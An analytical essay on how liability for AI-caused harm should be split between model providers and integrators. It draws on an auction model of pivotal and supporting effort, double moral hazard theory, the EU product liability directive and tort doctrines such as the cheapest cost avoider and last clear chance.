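# Dividing liability between AI providers and integrators: does the party pivotal to safety do more to prevent harm?

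## Providers, integrators and safety work that others cannot observe

At least two companies usually work on an AI product before anyone uses it. One company trains a general-purpose model, software that can answer questions on almost any subject, translate text and write computer code, and sells access to it. Another company builds the model into a specific product, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot or a tool for drafting contracts. If the product harms someone, a court may have to decide which company pays. Companies know this in advance, so the way the law divides liability affects how much each spends on preventing harm.

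Here, the *provider* is the company that trains the model, and the *integrator* is the company that builds on it. *Safety effort* means any work by either company that takes resources and makes harm less likely or less severe. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the two companies developer and deployer; Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, call them generalist and domain specialist. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" more broadly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act has one category for providers of general-purpose models and another for providers of AI systems, so an integrator can be a "provider" under the Act.

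### From training to harm

Real AI supply chains have more than two companies. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected news stories, press releases and company blogs about 36 large model providers and extracted every business relationship they could find. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, counted month by month. They call an organisation *upstream* of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient *downstream*. Many organisations are both. ByteDance, for example, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, so that chain has three companies before any user. Two companies are enough to show the problem, though, and the example here is an invented travel agency.

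The provider trains a model on a very large amount of text, trains it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, tests it, and puts it on sale. The travel agency buys access, writes a page of instructions ("answer questions about our holidays, be friendly"), connects the model to its booking system and puts the chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can get her money back if her father's illness forces her to cancel. The agency's terms allow no refund, but the instructions leave them out. The training text contained thousands of other firms' refund policies, so the chatbot produces a plausible one, a full refund up to 48 hours before departure. She books, cancels, and loses €2,000. The provider might have prevented this by training the model to decline more readily to answer when it lacks the information, and the agency by supplying its own terms or sending refund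 questions to staff.

Something close to this happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A chatbot on the airline's website told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, but the airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this. The tribunal held the airline liable and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal's decision does not identify who built it or whose technology it used.

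### What each company can do about safety

The provider first decides what training data to collect and what to filter out, then shapes the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses. To shape behaviour, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* recommends learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. The guidance also asks providers to evaluate a model's limitations thoroughly and document known weaknesses. Some of this work is hard to do anywhere else. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data works more reliably in the model itself than through overlapping safeguards in every product built on it.

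A provider's safety work continues after the sale. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and OpenAI cuts off its access if the requests continue, usually for seven days. Providers also set rules for people they never deal with directly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the businesses that build on its Claude models and the end users of their products. Monitoring like OpenAI's is designed to detect misuse, so it would be unlikely to catch a polite but false statement about refunds.

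The integrator writes the instructions and decides what the chatbot may read and do, and these permissions matter a great deal. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat expected harm as the product of the probability of failure, the value at risk, the authority the system holds, and how far an error spreads before someone notices. They offer this as a way of thinking and have not fitted it to data. By this reasoning, an agency whose chatbot can only draft refunds, with a person approving each one, has cut its expected losses even if the model errs as often as before.

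An integrator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the integrator's own material. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) explains that the provider supplies the base model and computing power for this, while the integrator supplies the data and knowledge of its field. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises integrators to attack their own application, for instance by trying to get it to ignore its instructions, and to have a person review outputs before anyone relies on them, especially when the stakes are high. The integrator can also keep logs of what the chatbot wrote and to whom, and pass the provider a scrambled identifier for each user, which OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* recommends to help detect abuse.

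### Why others cannot check the work

The agency can try the model out and read whatever the provider publishes about its tests, but it cannot tell whether the provider spent a week or six months looking for invented answers, or which findings it left out. The provider receives the agency's requests and instructions on its servers, but it does not know the agency's refund terms, so it cannot tell whether an answer about refunds is right. It also cannot tell whether the employee who is supposed to review the transcripts reads them. If the agency downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the provider may see nothing.

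Commercial secrecy explains part of this, but Reed and colleagues add two causes that openness would not remove. A company may not know that it has created a risk, and a risk may arise from how two companies' technologies interact and appear only when someone uses the finished product. In their account, the provider knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it. The integrator, often smaller and less technically capable, adapts the model for the setting where the harm occurs. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains also lack the modularity and redundancy that let other industries isolate and replace a faulty part.

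A court gets involved later and has less information. It sees the harm, but harm depends partly on luck. A careless company can go years without an accident, while a careful one can have an accident in its first month. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), tracing a harmful output to one design choice in a model with billions of parameters takes at least the expertise and resources to audit a black box, and ideally access to proprietary systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), however, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, and if the defendant withholds it, the court presumes that the product was defective. This helps the victim after an accident, but it doesn't let the agency inspect the provider's testing before signing up.

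### Moral hazard on both sides

*Moral hazard* arises when one person chooses how much care to take, others cannot verify the choice, and those others bear part of the harm from carelessness. A bicycle owner with full theft insurance, for example, has less reason to lock the bicycle. In *double moral hazard*, two parties each choose a level of effort that the other cannot verify or write into a contract, and each bears only part of the result.

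Franchising is the usual example. The owner of a restaurant brand advertises and protects its reputation, while the local franchisee runs the kitchen. If only the franchisee's effort mattered, the owner could charge a fixed fee and let the franchisee keep all the profit, which would give the franchisee every reason to work. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, describe this as selling the firm. But the owner's effort matters too, and an owner who receives only a fixed fee gains nothing from advertising. Franchise contracts therefore usually give the owner a share of the revenue, so that each side has some reason to work, though less than if it kept everything.

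The same arithmetic applies to losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that another round of testing would cost the provider €60,000 and reduce expected harm by €100,000, and that having staff review the chatbot's answers would cost the agency the same amount and reduce expected harm by the same amount. Both precautions are worth taking. But if each company expects to pay for half of any harm, a *loss share* of 50%, each would spend €60,000 to save €50,000, so neither takes its precaution. Raising the provider's share above 60% would make testing worthwhile for the provider, but it would push the agency's share below 40% and make staff review even less attractive. As long as the two companies together pay exactly what the victim lost, no fixed split will lead both to take their precautions.

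### What a liability rule has to settle

Under *strict liability* a company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if its care fell below a legal standard. In principle negligence solves the problem in the calculation above, because if the court requires both precautions and can tell who skipped one, each company will spend €60,000 to avoid liability for the whole €100,000. But this only works if the court can observe each company's effort, which is difficult. The tribunal in *Moffatt* could easily apply a negligence standard because the chatbot contradicted the airline's own website and the airline offered no evidence of care. A dispute between an airline and its model provider over whose testing was inadequate would have been much harder to decide. Strict liability spares the court that inquiry, though victims normally still have to prove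 something. Under the EU directive, which applies liability without fault to software, including AI systems, they must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The travel agency's customer would get nothing under it, because a purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability. If a wrong answer about vaccinations had made her ill, she might have a claim, provided the court found a defect in the software and not merely bad information, which the directive does not count as a product.

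When two companies are liable for the same harm, the law must also decide how much the victim can collect from each. Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the full amount from either company. Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each company owes her only its own share. The difference matters most when one of them cannot pay. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the €2,000 to the provider and 40% to the agency, and the agency is bankrupt. Under several liability, the customer receives €1,200 and loses the other €800. Under joint and several liability, she receives the full €2,000 from the provider, which must then try to recover €800 from the bankrupt agency. The EU directive imposes joint and several liability.

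A company that has paid the victim can claim *contribution* from the others who were liable. If both companies are solvent, the share of the loss that each expects to bear, and so its incentive to take care, depends more on contribution than on whom the victim sues. Safety work that others cannot observe also causes the most difficulty at this stage. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* gives the example of one company that supplies training data, a second that trains the base model, a third that fine-tunes it and a fourth that deploys it, and argues that it is difficult to prove how much each company contributed to a harm. The directive leaves contribution largely to national law, and the companies' own contract can again change who bears the loss.

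### Losses that fall on outsiders

Without a liability rule, the customer bears the €2,000 loss. She was not a party to the deal between the provider and the agency, and neither had to consider her possible loss when they agreed on a price or decided how much testing to pay for. Economists call this kind of cost an *externality*. Market pressure gives both firms some incentive to prevent such losses, since an agency with a reputation for false promises loses bookings and may switch to another model provider. That incentive is weak where customers cannot judge a chatbot's quality before they rely on it, and weaker still where the victim is not a customer of either firm, such as a stranger whose personal details a chatbot discloses.

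Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that when the harm to others is large and outsiders can see little, liability has to restore the incentive to take care, because publishing information will not. Drawing on the economics of accident law, they add that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one from liability encourages it to invest too little in preventing that harm. Laufer and colleagues similarly warn that safety regulation applying only to model creators could give integrators a "free pass". These theoretical arguments do not establish how large each company's share of liability should be.

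A recent result in auction theory suggests one way to set the shares of liability. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration*, study sales in which the seller and the winning bidder both keep working on the asset afterwards, but the contract cannot specify either party's effort. They call a party *pivotal* if the joint result is zero without its effort, and they prove that under the best contract for the seller, the pivotal party works harder than the party supporting it. Their examples are drug licences, patents and franchises, where the parties produce something of value. The paper does not cover accidents, so applying its result to AI safety requires a separate argument.

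The remaining questions are whether the party pivotal to safety does more safety work than the other, and whether the answer should decide who pays.

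## The economic model in which one party's effort is pivotal

In the model of Wang, Wang and Xu, a seller auctions an asset, then she and the winning bidder both work on it. Since a contract cannot fix their efforts, it can only divide the resulting value. Wang, Wang and Xu look for the auction and the division that earn the seller the most money. They do not discuss accidents or liability, and they always use "value" to mean a benefit.

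In one of the paper's examples, a regulator sells licences to use radio spectrum. In rural markets the regulator's own spending on infrastructure keeps the service going whatever the operator does, so the regulator, as seller, is pivotal and the operator supports it. In cities the licence produces nothing unless the operator builds a network, so the operator, as winner, is pivotal and the regulator supports it. Wang, Wang and Xu expect their results to help with franchises, patent licences, infrastructure concessions and the right to operate a platform.

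### The order of events

Each bidder knows how productive the asset would be in his hands, but the seller does not. The model represents this productivity with a single number, θ, which economists call the bidder's *type*. A high θ means that the asset starts out highly productive, before anyone does supporting work.

The seller first announces the rules of the auction, including what the winner will pay. The payment is *linear*, meaning a sum of cash plus a fixed percentage of the value the asset later produces. The bidders compete, and the outcome reveals the winner's type to the seller. The seller and winner then choose their efforts at the same time, the asset produces its value, and they divide it as agreed. The seller can commit to the rules and the percentage, but neither she nor the winner can commit to working hard afterwards.

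Only the percentage affects effort, because the cash payment is the same however hard anyone works. The seller can therefore use the percentage to influence how much work both sides do, and the cash payment to collect money.

### How much each party works

Write x for the supporting party's effort and y for the pivotal party's effort. The value of the asset is

value = (θ + x) × y

The value is zero whenever y is zero, but it is still θy when x is zero. Each party pays the cost of its own effort, x²/2 or y²/2, so each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. The supporting party receives a share σ of the value, and the pivotal party receives the remaining 1 − σ.

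The supporting party chooses x to make σ(θ + x)y − x²/2 as large as possible. One more unit of support adds y to the value, of which the supporting party keeps σy, and the extra unit costs it x. It stops where the gain equals the cost:

x = σy

The pivotal party chooses y to make (1 − σ)(θ + x)y − y²/2 as large as possible. One more unit of its effort adds θ + x to the value, so it stops at

y = (1 − σ)(θ + x)

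Each party's best choice depends on the other's. Putting x = σy into the second equation gives y = (1 − σ)(θ + σy), and collecting the terms in y gives

y = (1 − σ)θ / (1 − σ(1 − σ))

x = σ(1 − σ)θ / (1 − σ(1 − σ))

For example, if θ is 21 and the split is even, the pivotal party's effort is 14, the supporting party's is 7, and the asset is worth 28 × 14 = 392. Each party receives 196, but effort costs the pivotal party 98 and the supporting party only 24.5, so the pivotal party ends up with less despite working twice as hard.

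If the supporting party gets only 20%, pivotal effort rises to 20, supporting effort falls to 4, and the value rises to 500. If the supporting party gets 80%, pivotal effort falls to 5, supporting effort is again 4, and the value is 125. The supporting party works no harder for 80% than for 20% because the pivotal party's lower effort offsets the larger share. Raising the supporting party's share above half reduces the effort of both parties.

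### Why the pivotal party works harder at any split

The equation x = σy means that the supporting party's effort is always the fraction σ of the pivotal party's. With half the value, it does half as much. Wang, Wang and Xu state their comparison for the contract that is best for the seller, but this ratio holds for any split that leaves both parties something.

This is mostly because of how the two efforts combine. Pivotal effort y multiplies supporting effort x, so each unit of support adds y to the value. Even a supporting party that kept the whole value would therefore stop at x = y. Each unit of pivotal effort adds θ + x, which is more than x, because pivotal effort also multiplies the starting productivity θ.

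An indispensable party does not always do more than the party supporting it. Suppose each unit of support counted one and a half times, so that the value was (θ + 1.5x)y. The value would still be zero without the pivotal party's effort, but a supporting party with an 80% share would do 20% more than the pivotal party. The result that the pivotal party does more also depends on the two parties having the same costs, because a supporting party with low enough costs could do more instead.

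### How the seller chooses the split

A seller who knew every bidder's type could choose the split that produced the most value net of effort, and then take the gain in cash. Under the paper's formula, this joint surplus is highest when the pivotal party holds about 68% of the value, whether that party is the seller or the winning bidder. The seller chooses a different split because she does not know the bidders' types.

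A productive bidder can bid as if he were a less productive one, accept the contract meant for that bidder, and profit from the difference. To discourage this, the seller has to let productive bidders keep some profit, which economists call an *information rent*. The rent is larger when the contracts for less productive winners are more attractive to productive bidders, so the seller makes those contracts less attractive. She generally takes a larger percentage from less productive winners, although this makes them work less, and a smaller percentage with more cash from more productive winners.

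The seller chooses the bidder with the highest *virtual surplus*, which is the joint surplus minus his information rent. If her expectations differ across bidders, the winner may not be the most productive one. The number of bidders affects who wins and how much cash he pays, but not the percentage for a given type.

Wang, Wang and Xu show that an ascending auction can do this. A displayed price rises, and bidders drop out when it exceeds the most they will accept. The last bidder can let the price keep rising after his last rival leaves, and he may want to, because a higher final price gives him a larger share of the value.

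The paper's first comparison, Proposition 1, concerns these shares. For a winner of any given type, the seller takes a larger share when she is pivotal than when the winner is. A pivotal winner always keeps something, because with no share he would do no work, and there would be nothing for the seller to take. A supporting winner may keep nothing at all. If he does no work, the pivotal seller can still produce value from θ alone, and by leaving him nothing she removes any reason for a stronger bidder to imitate him. This happens for every type up to a threshold, the θ at which

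(1 − F(θ)) / (θ f(θ)) = 1

where F(θ) is the probability that a bidder's type is θ or lower and f(θ) is the density of types at that point.

For example, if a bidder's type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5. The paper's conditions for the best contract then give the following shares and efforts.

| Winner's type | Pivotal party | Winner keeps | Winner's effort | Seller's effort |
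|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | winner | 42% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | seller | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | winner | 59% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | seller | 27% | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | winner | 68% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 1.00 | seller | 32% | 0.28 | 0.87 |

In the first row, the winner is pivotal and keeps less than half, but he still works harder than the seller. The pivotal party is therefore guaranteed a majority share only when it is the seller. A pivotal seller always keeps at least about 68%.

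The table also shows that the seller's revenue-maximising split maximises joint surplus only for the most productive winner. For every other winner, she takes a larger share than the surplus-maximising split would give her, whichever party is pivotal. With a pivotal winner of type 0.5, joint surplus is about a quarter below its peak. Joint surplus counts only the seller and the winner, because the deal affects nobody else in this model.

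The model also has no ideal level of effort to compare these figures with. If the two parties could commit to equal efforts of any size t, their joint surplus would be θt, which grows without limit as t increases. We can therefore use the formula to rank one split against another, but not to measure how far the parties' efforts fall short of the ideal.

### Comparing efforts and revenue

Proposition 2 establishes that the pivotal party works harder than the supporting party, which follows from x = σy. It also establishes that the winner and the seller each work harder in a sale where they are pivotal than in one where they are supporting.

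This second comparison, unlike the first, depends on how the seller sets the shares. A party that holds the same share s in both roles works harder when it is pivotal, by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so with a 50% share it works twice as hard. But if, with θ again at 21, a party moves from supporting with a 50% share to being pivotal with a 10% share, its effort drops from 7 to about 2.3. This cannot happen in the best contract for the seller, because she gives each party a larger share when that party is pivotal, but it could happen under a split that someone else imposed.

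According to Proposition 3, the seller earns more when she is pivotal, for any distribution of types, even though she works harder and bears the cost. The paper's introduction attributes this gain to lower information rents alone, while the discussion after the proposition adds that the joint surplus is higher.

Lower information rents are the safer explanation. In the paper's algebra, joint surplus depends on the size of the pivotal party's share, not on which party is pivotal, so any difference in surplus must come from the shares the seller picks. In the illustration above, surplus is usually higher when the seller is pivotal, but not always. For a winner of type 0.5, it is about 0.133 if the winner is pivotal and 0.125 if the seller is. The seller still prefers to be pivotal, because after information rents the sale is worth about 0.074 to her if the winner is pivotal and the full 0.125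 if she is. She keeps the full amount because the winner then has no share, so stronger bidders gain nothing by imitating him.

### Other ways of combining the two efforts

Wang, Wang and Xu also consider efforts that can replace each other. For instance, a franchise brand's national advertising may replace local promotion, and a government's oversight of a building project may replace the contractor's own controls. In the extreme case, the value is θ(x + y), and neither party is pivotal because either can produce value alone. The return on a unit of effort is θ whatever the other party does, so each party's effort is its share times θ, and the party with the larger share works harder.

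The seller sets her own share in this case at

½ × (1 + (1 − F(θ)) / (θ f(θ)))

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. She therefore never takes less than half, and never works less than the winner. With types spread evenly between 0 and 1, she takes two-thirds from a winner of type 0.75 and works twice as hard as he does. Nothing about the work makes her more important. She works harder because she wrote the contract.

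If the value is θxy instead, both parties are indispensable, so neither is merely supporting or uniquely pivotal. The two conditions become x = σθy and y = (1 − σ)θx, and substituting the first into the second gives y = σ(1 − σ)θ²y. This holds if neither party works, since neither gains from working on an asset that the other puts no effort into. It can hold with positive effort only if σ(1 − σ)θ² equals exactly 1. If it is less than 1, each party responds to the other's effort by doing a little less, until both do nothing; if it is greater than 1, each responds by doing more, without end. Wang, Wang and Xu prove a version of this for a seller who is unsure of the winner's type, and they set the case aside.

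The trouble comes from combining a pure product with this particular cost curve, so it is weak evidence about mutual dependence in general. The paper gives no ranking of the parties' efforts when both are indispensable, but a small change to its assumptions would produce one. If the cost of effort were one third of effort cubed, so that costs rose faster, both parties would settle at positive efforts, and the one with the larger share would work harder.

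The last extension lets importance vary by degrees. The value becomes

(ζθ + seller's effort) × ((1 − ζ)θ + winner's effort)

where ζ is a number between 0 and 1. At ζ = 0 the seller is pivotal, and at ζ = 1 the winner is. In between, the asset produces something even if one party does nothing, so neither is pivotal in the strict sense, but the seller's effort is the more critical when ζ is below a half. Wang, Wang and Xu find that the highest revenue the seller could hope for comes at a ζ of a half or less. Given the choice, and provided some technical conditions hold there, she would arrange things so that her own effort mattered at least as much as the winner's.

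Between the two extremes, which party exerts more effort depends on how the value is split. When ζ = 0.25, the seller's effort is clearly the more critical, but if she receives only 10% of the value, solving the two conditions gives an effort of about 0.11θ for her and about 0.32θ for the winner. So a party that matters more, without being indispensable, may well do less. This is the most important limit on the paper's result, because few real contributions are worth exactly nothing without the other party's work.

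### Earlier work on sharing contracts

The idea that contracts should reward the party whose effort matters more predates this model. In *Revisiting the Eswaran-Kotwal Model of Tenancy*, Ghatak and Mookherjee (2024) restate Eswaran and Kotwal's 1985 theory of sharecropping, in which a tenant pays rent as a share of the harvest. The landlord manages the farm by choosing crops, getting seed and fertiliser, and selling the produce, while the tenant cultivates the land. Neither can observe the other's effort, so each needs a stake in the result.

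In the simplified version that Ghatak and Mookherjee use, the two efforts add up instead of multiplying. Each party's effort equals its share times the productivity of its task, and the best share for the tenant is

(productivity of cultivation)² / ((productivity of management)² + (productivity of cultivation)²)

If cultivation is twice as productive as management, the tenant should get 4/5 of the harvest. At that split the tenant works harder than the landlord, but only because the contract rewards the more productive task. If the landlord got 4/5 instead, he would do twice as much as the tenant. In the auction model, the same party works harder even after such a change, because the value of the support depends on the pivotal work it multiplies.

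No split gets both parties to do as much as would be best for them jointly. Cong and Zhou (2021), in *Optimal Contract under Double Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, trace this to a 1982 result by Holmström on production by teams. The payments to the two parties must add up to the output, whatever it is, so each party bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only part of what that effort produces. For the same reason, no fixed split worked in the earlier example of the model provider and the travel agency. A contract can at most achieve what economists call the *second best*, the best result available when nobody can verify effort.

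A separate question is why contracts should use a fixed percentage at all. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, showed that a linear contract can be optimal when both sides choose hidden efforts, and that tailoring its terms to each partner may gain little or nothing. This matched the real contracts they wanted to explain, which are simple and vary less between partners than earlier theory had suggested. Carroll and Bolte point out that the proof requires output to depend on the two efforts only through a single combined measure, and they credit Kim and Wang (1998) with the objection that many other contracts would then do just as well. Carroll and Bolte instead defend linear contracts as robust to uncertainty. If the agent keeps a quarter of the output and expects to gain at least 1,000 from the deal, the principal can count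 on at least 3,000 without knowing what the agent will do.

Wang, Wang and Xu assume a linear payment because it is tractable and practical, so their "best" contract is the best linear one. Unlike Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine, they have the seller vary the percentage with the winner's type. She gains from this because bidders have private information that she wants them to reveal.

Other terms of a contract can change how hard the parties work. Romano (1994), in *Double Moral Hazard and Resale Price Maintenance*, studied a wholesaler and a retailer whose sales depend on the retail price and on a hidden choice that each of them makes. Controlling the retail price corrects one distortion but also affects the two hidden choices, so the wholesaler may do best by setting a minimum price in some cases and a maximum price in others.

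In all of these models the parties choose the split themselves, but in West Bengal the law intervened in sharecropping contracts. After 1978 the state government let tenants register their contracts under a programme called Operation Barga, which guaranteed registered tenants a minimum share of the harvest and limited landlords' power to evict them. Ghatak and Mookherjee report that two empirical studies, one by Ghatak and colleagues and one by Mookherjee and colleagues, found that farm productivity rose, including on farms whose tenants had not registered.

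Eswaran and Kotwal's theory does not easily explain this. If landlord and tenant had already agreed on the best split, a higher compulsory share for the tenant could raise output where cultivation mattered more than management, but it would lower their joint earnings net of effort. And if they could opt out of registration, they would return to the old split and the landlord would compensate the tenant in cash, so the law would transfer money to the tenant without changing how either worked.

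Ghatak and Mookherjee answer that a tenant without savings cannot pay up front for a larger share, so the landlord may keep the tenant's share below the level that would be best for both together. A law that strengthens the tenant's position can then raise output. Wang, Wang and Xu put no limit on what the winning bidder can pay.

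## The view that liability should follow the pivotal party

On this view, the company whose safety effort is indispensable should bear the largest share of the loss after an accident. This pivotal party can be either the provider or the integrator. Wang and colleagues describe a university that licenses AI algorithms to technology companies as pivotal, because the technology becomes obsolete without the university's continued research. In their example of ByteDance selling the right to run TikTok in the United States, the buyer is pivotal because it has to find users, deal with advertisers and moderate content, while ByteDance supports it with the algorithm.

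Neither example involves an accident, so the view needs a version of the model in which effort prevents harm. The view also has older support in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Colorado recently enacted something close to it.

### From value created to accidents avoided

Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website to tell customers whether a manufacturer has recalled a medicine. The pharmacy keeps the list of recalls, and a provider's model reads it. A customer gets a warning only if the recall is on the list and the model reads the list correctly. Multiplying the two chances gives

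probability of no accident = (θ + x) × y

Here y is the pharmacy's work on the list, θ is how reliably the model reads such lists when the pharmacy buys it, and x is the improvement the provider adds afterwards. If the pharmacy never fills in the list, no customer gets a warning, however good the model is. The pharmacy is therefore pivotal and the provider supports it.

Set the loss from an accident at 1, so that the expected loss is 1 − (θ + x)y, and let σ be the provider's loss share. The provider wants to minimise its part of the expected loss plus the cost of its effort:

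σ(1 − (θ + x)y) + x²/2

This leads to the same efforts as in the auction model, x = σy for the provider and y = (1 − σ)(θ + x) for the pharmacy, because a company that bears 30% of a loss has the same reason to work as one that receives 30% of a gain.

The accident version is in one respect more natural than the version about value, because accidents already involve chance. If value depended only on effort, a court could infer the effort from the value, so Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that the real value also contains a random term, which they leave out for simplicity.

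The translation works only under certain conditions. The probability cannot exceed 1, and it stays below 1 at every split if θ is below about 0.9. In the pharmacy example, the model's reading accuracy, θ + x, is also a probability, so θ must be 0.75 or less. The law must fix the shares in advance, and the two companies must together pay the whole loss, as solvent companies would under strict liability but not always under negligence. The price of the model must also leave both companies willing to trade, because they are now dividing a burden instead of a profit. The most demanding condition is that an accident must be certain if the pivotal party does nothing.

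### What each split achieves

Define the net benefit as the probability of avoiding the accident minus what both companies spend on effort. With x and y at the levels the companies choose, it equals

θ² × (1 − 2σ² + 2σ³ − σ⁴) / (2 × (1 − σ + σ²)²)

This is the same quantity as the joint surplus in the auction model. If the two companies have equal costs (a = b = 1), it is highest when the pivotal party bears about 68% of the loss and the supporting party about 32%. A lawmaker has no reason to copy the seller's revenue-maximising split. For θ = 0.7, the splits compare as follows.

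| Pivotal party's loss share | Pivotal effort | Supporting effort | Chance of avoiding the accident | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0 | 49% | 0.50θ² |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.07 | 53% | 0.59θ² |
| 68% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 54% | 0.69θ² |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 44% | 0.61θ² |
| 32% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 26% | 0.40θ² |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Releasing the pivotal party from all liability is the worst choice, because a party that bears none of the loss makes no effort to prevent harm. The provider's support works by multiplying that effort, so it has no effect either, and an accident is certain. A liability rule should therefore always assign the pivotal party some share of the loss.

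It should never charge that party alone either. Leaving the whole loss with the pharmacy gives a net benefit of 0.50θ², less than an equal split gives. Shifting 10% of the loss to the provider raises the net benefit by almost a fifth. The pharmacy's effort drops by only about 1%, because the provider has started to improve the model and each hour spent on the list now prevents more harm.

The exact percentage matters less than these two warnings, because any share between 60% and 80% for the pivotal party gives at least 95% of the highest net benefit. A lawmaker who wanted only to reduce accidents, regardless of cost, would put about 77% on the pivotal party.

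A court loses more by misidentifying the pivotal party than it gains by identifying it correctly. If it mistakenly puts 68% of the loss on the supporting party, the net benefit is 0.40θ², compared with 0.61θ² from an equal split. A court that always divided losses 68/32 would have to identify the pivotal party correctly about 72% of the time to do better, on average, than one that always divided them equally.

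These results only rank the splits against each other. Nobody has fitted the model to accident data, and the very high accident rates in the table come from invented numbers. Even the best split falls well short of what the companies could achieve if they could commit to their efforts. The gains from commitment were unlimited in the auction model, but they are limited here because neither the list nor the AI model's reading of it can improve once both are perfect. With θ at 0.7, that outcome has a net benefit of about 0.46, compared with 0.34 for the best split.

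### Whether working harder is a reason to pay more

A liability rule should depend on how much each company's effort changes when its share of the loss changes, not on which company does more of the safety work. In this model, the pivotal party works harder at any split that leaves it a share, so its greater effort is not a reason to choose one split over another, including one that makes it pay more.

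The model can answer that question too. When a rule shifts a little of the loss between the companies, the net benefit changes by

(1 − σ)y × (change in x) + σ(θ + x) × (change in y)

The terms (1 − σ)y and σ(θ + x) measure how much an extra unit of each company's effort would benefit the other company. Neither company considers this benefit when choosing its effort. Starting from an equal split, moving one percentage point of the loss to the pivotal party raises its effort by about 0.013θ and leaves the supporting party's effort almost unchanged. Such moves are worthwhile until the pivotal party bears about 68% of the loss. Beyond that, the supporting party reduces its effort enough to outweigh the gain.

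The two tests agree in this model, but they can give different answers. Suppose the pharmacy would keep a good list even without liability, because it would lose its licence if it didn't. Making it liable then adds nothing to its effort. Only the provider responds to liability, so the best rule puts the entire loss on the provider, even though the pharmacy's work is indispensable and it works at least as hard as the provider. The warning against releasing the pivotal party from liability holds only where liability increases that party's effort.

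A defender of the view can reply that courts cannot measure how a company's effort would respond to a different liability rule, but can sometimes tell whose work an application could not do without. "Follow the pivotal party" would then be a rule of thumb for finding the company whose effort is most worth increasing. I would put more weight on this reply than on any argument about who works harder, though it assumes that no licence, regulator or concern for reputation already gives that company enough reason to take care.

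### The cheapest cost avoider and the last clear chance

Lawyers and economists have long argued for placing a loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, known as the *cheapest cost avoider*. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), the American legal scholars Calabresi and Hirschoff built a test for strict liability on this idea. Under the Learned Hand test for negligence, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court instead decides only which party was in the better position to make that comparison and act on it, and that party bears the loss.

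This principle is closer to a test of whose effort would respond to liability than of who works harder. It also separates liability from blame. The Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, illustrates this with a factory that pollutes a household's surroundings. The factory often has the best information about its operations and the most control over them, which is a reason to hold it strictly liable. But if the household could avoid the harm more cheaply by moving, the principle may require it to move, even though it did nothing wrong.

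The cheapest cost avoider need not be the pivotal party. If the pharmacy could prevent an accident for €1,000 and the provider could prevent it for €60,000, neither is indispensable, and there is a good case for placing the whole loss on the pharmacy. Where the two parties' efforts multiply each other, placing the whole loss on one party gives only 0.50θ².

The two approaches also differ in how they handle changes in cost. In the accident model, the best split depends on the cost coefficients a and b only through their product. If either company's effort becomes twice as expensive, the pivotal party's best share rises from 68% to about 77%, and if either's becomes half as expensive, it falls to about 59%. So when the pivotal party's own precautions become more expensive, its best share of the loss rises in the model, whereas the cheapest cost avoider approach would favour putting more of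 the loss on the other company.

The old common-law doctrine of *last clear chance* assigned liability by timing instead. It let a careless victim recover the full loss from a defendant who had the final opportunity to avoid the accident. In *Davies v. Mann*, an English case from 1842, a man left his donkey on the highway with its forefeet tied together, and a wagon ran it down. The owner recovered the donkey's value because the driver could have avoided it with ordinary care.

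The economic case for last clear chance is that the second party should still take care after the first has failed to. Donald Wittman's 1981 article on the doctrine treats precautions taken in turn as inputs that need the right price. Applied to AI, the doctrine would usually place liability on the integrator, which decides whether to put the finished product in front of customers. But unlike the wagon driver, who could see the donkey, an integrator often cannot see which tests the provider skipped. A provider that monitors requests may also have a later chance to step in.

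Tort law has never had a single rule for cases where one party's carelessness follows another's. A party that negligently enables someone else's wrong can share responsibility with the wrongdoer, whereas last clear chance leaves only one of them responsible. Most American states have since replaced last clear chance as a separate doctrine with comparative fault, which divides the loss. Comparative fault is closer to the model's result because a court can make one party bear more of the loss without making it bear all of it.

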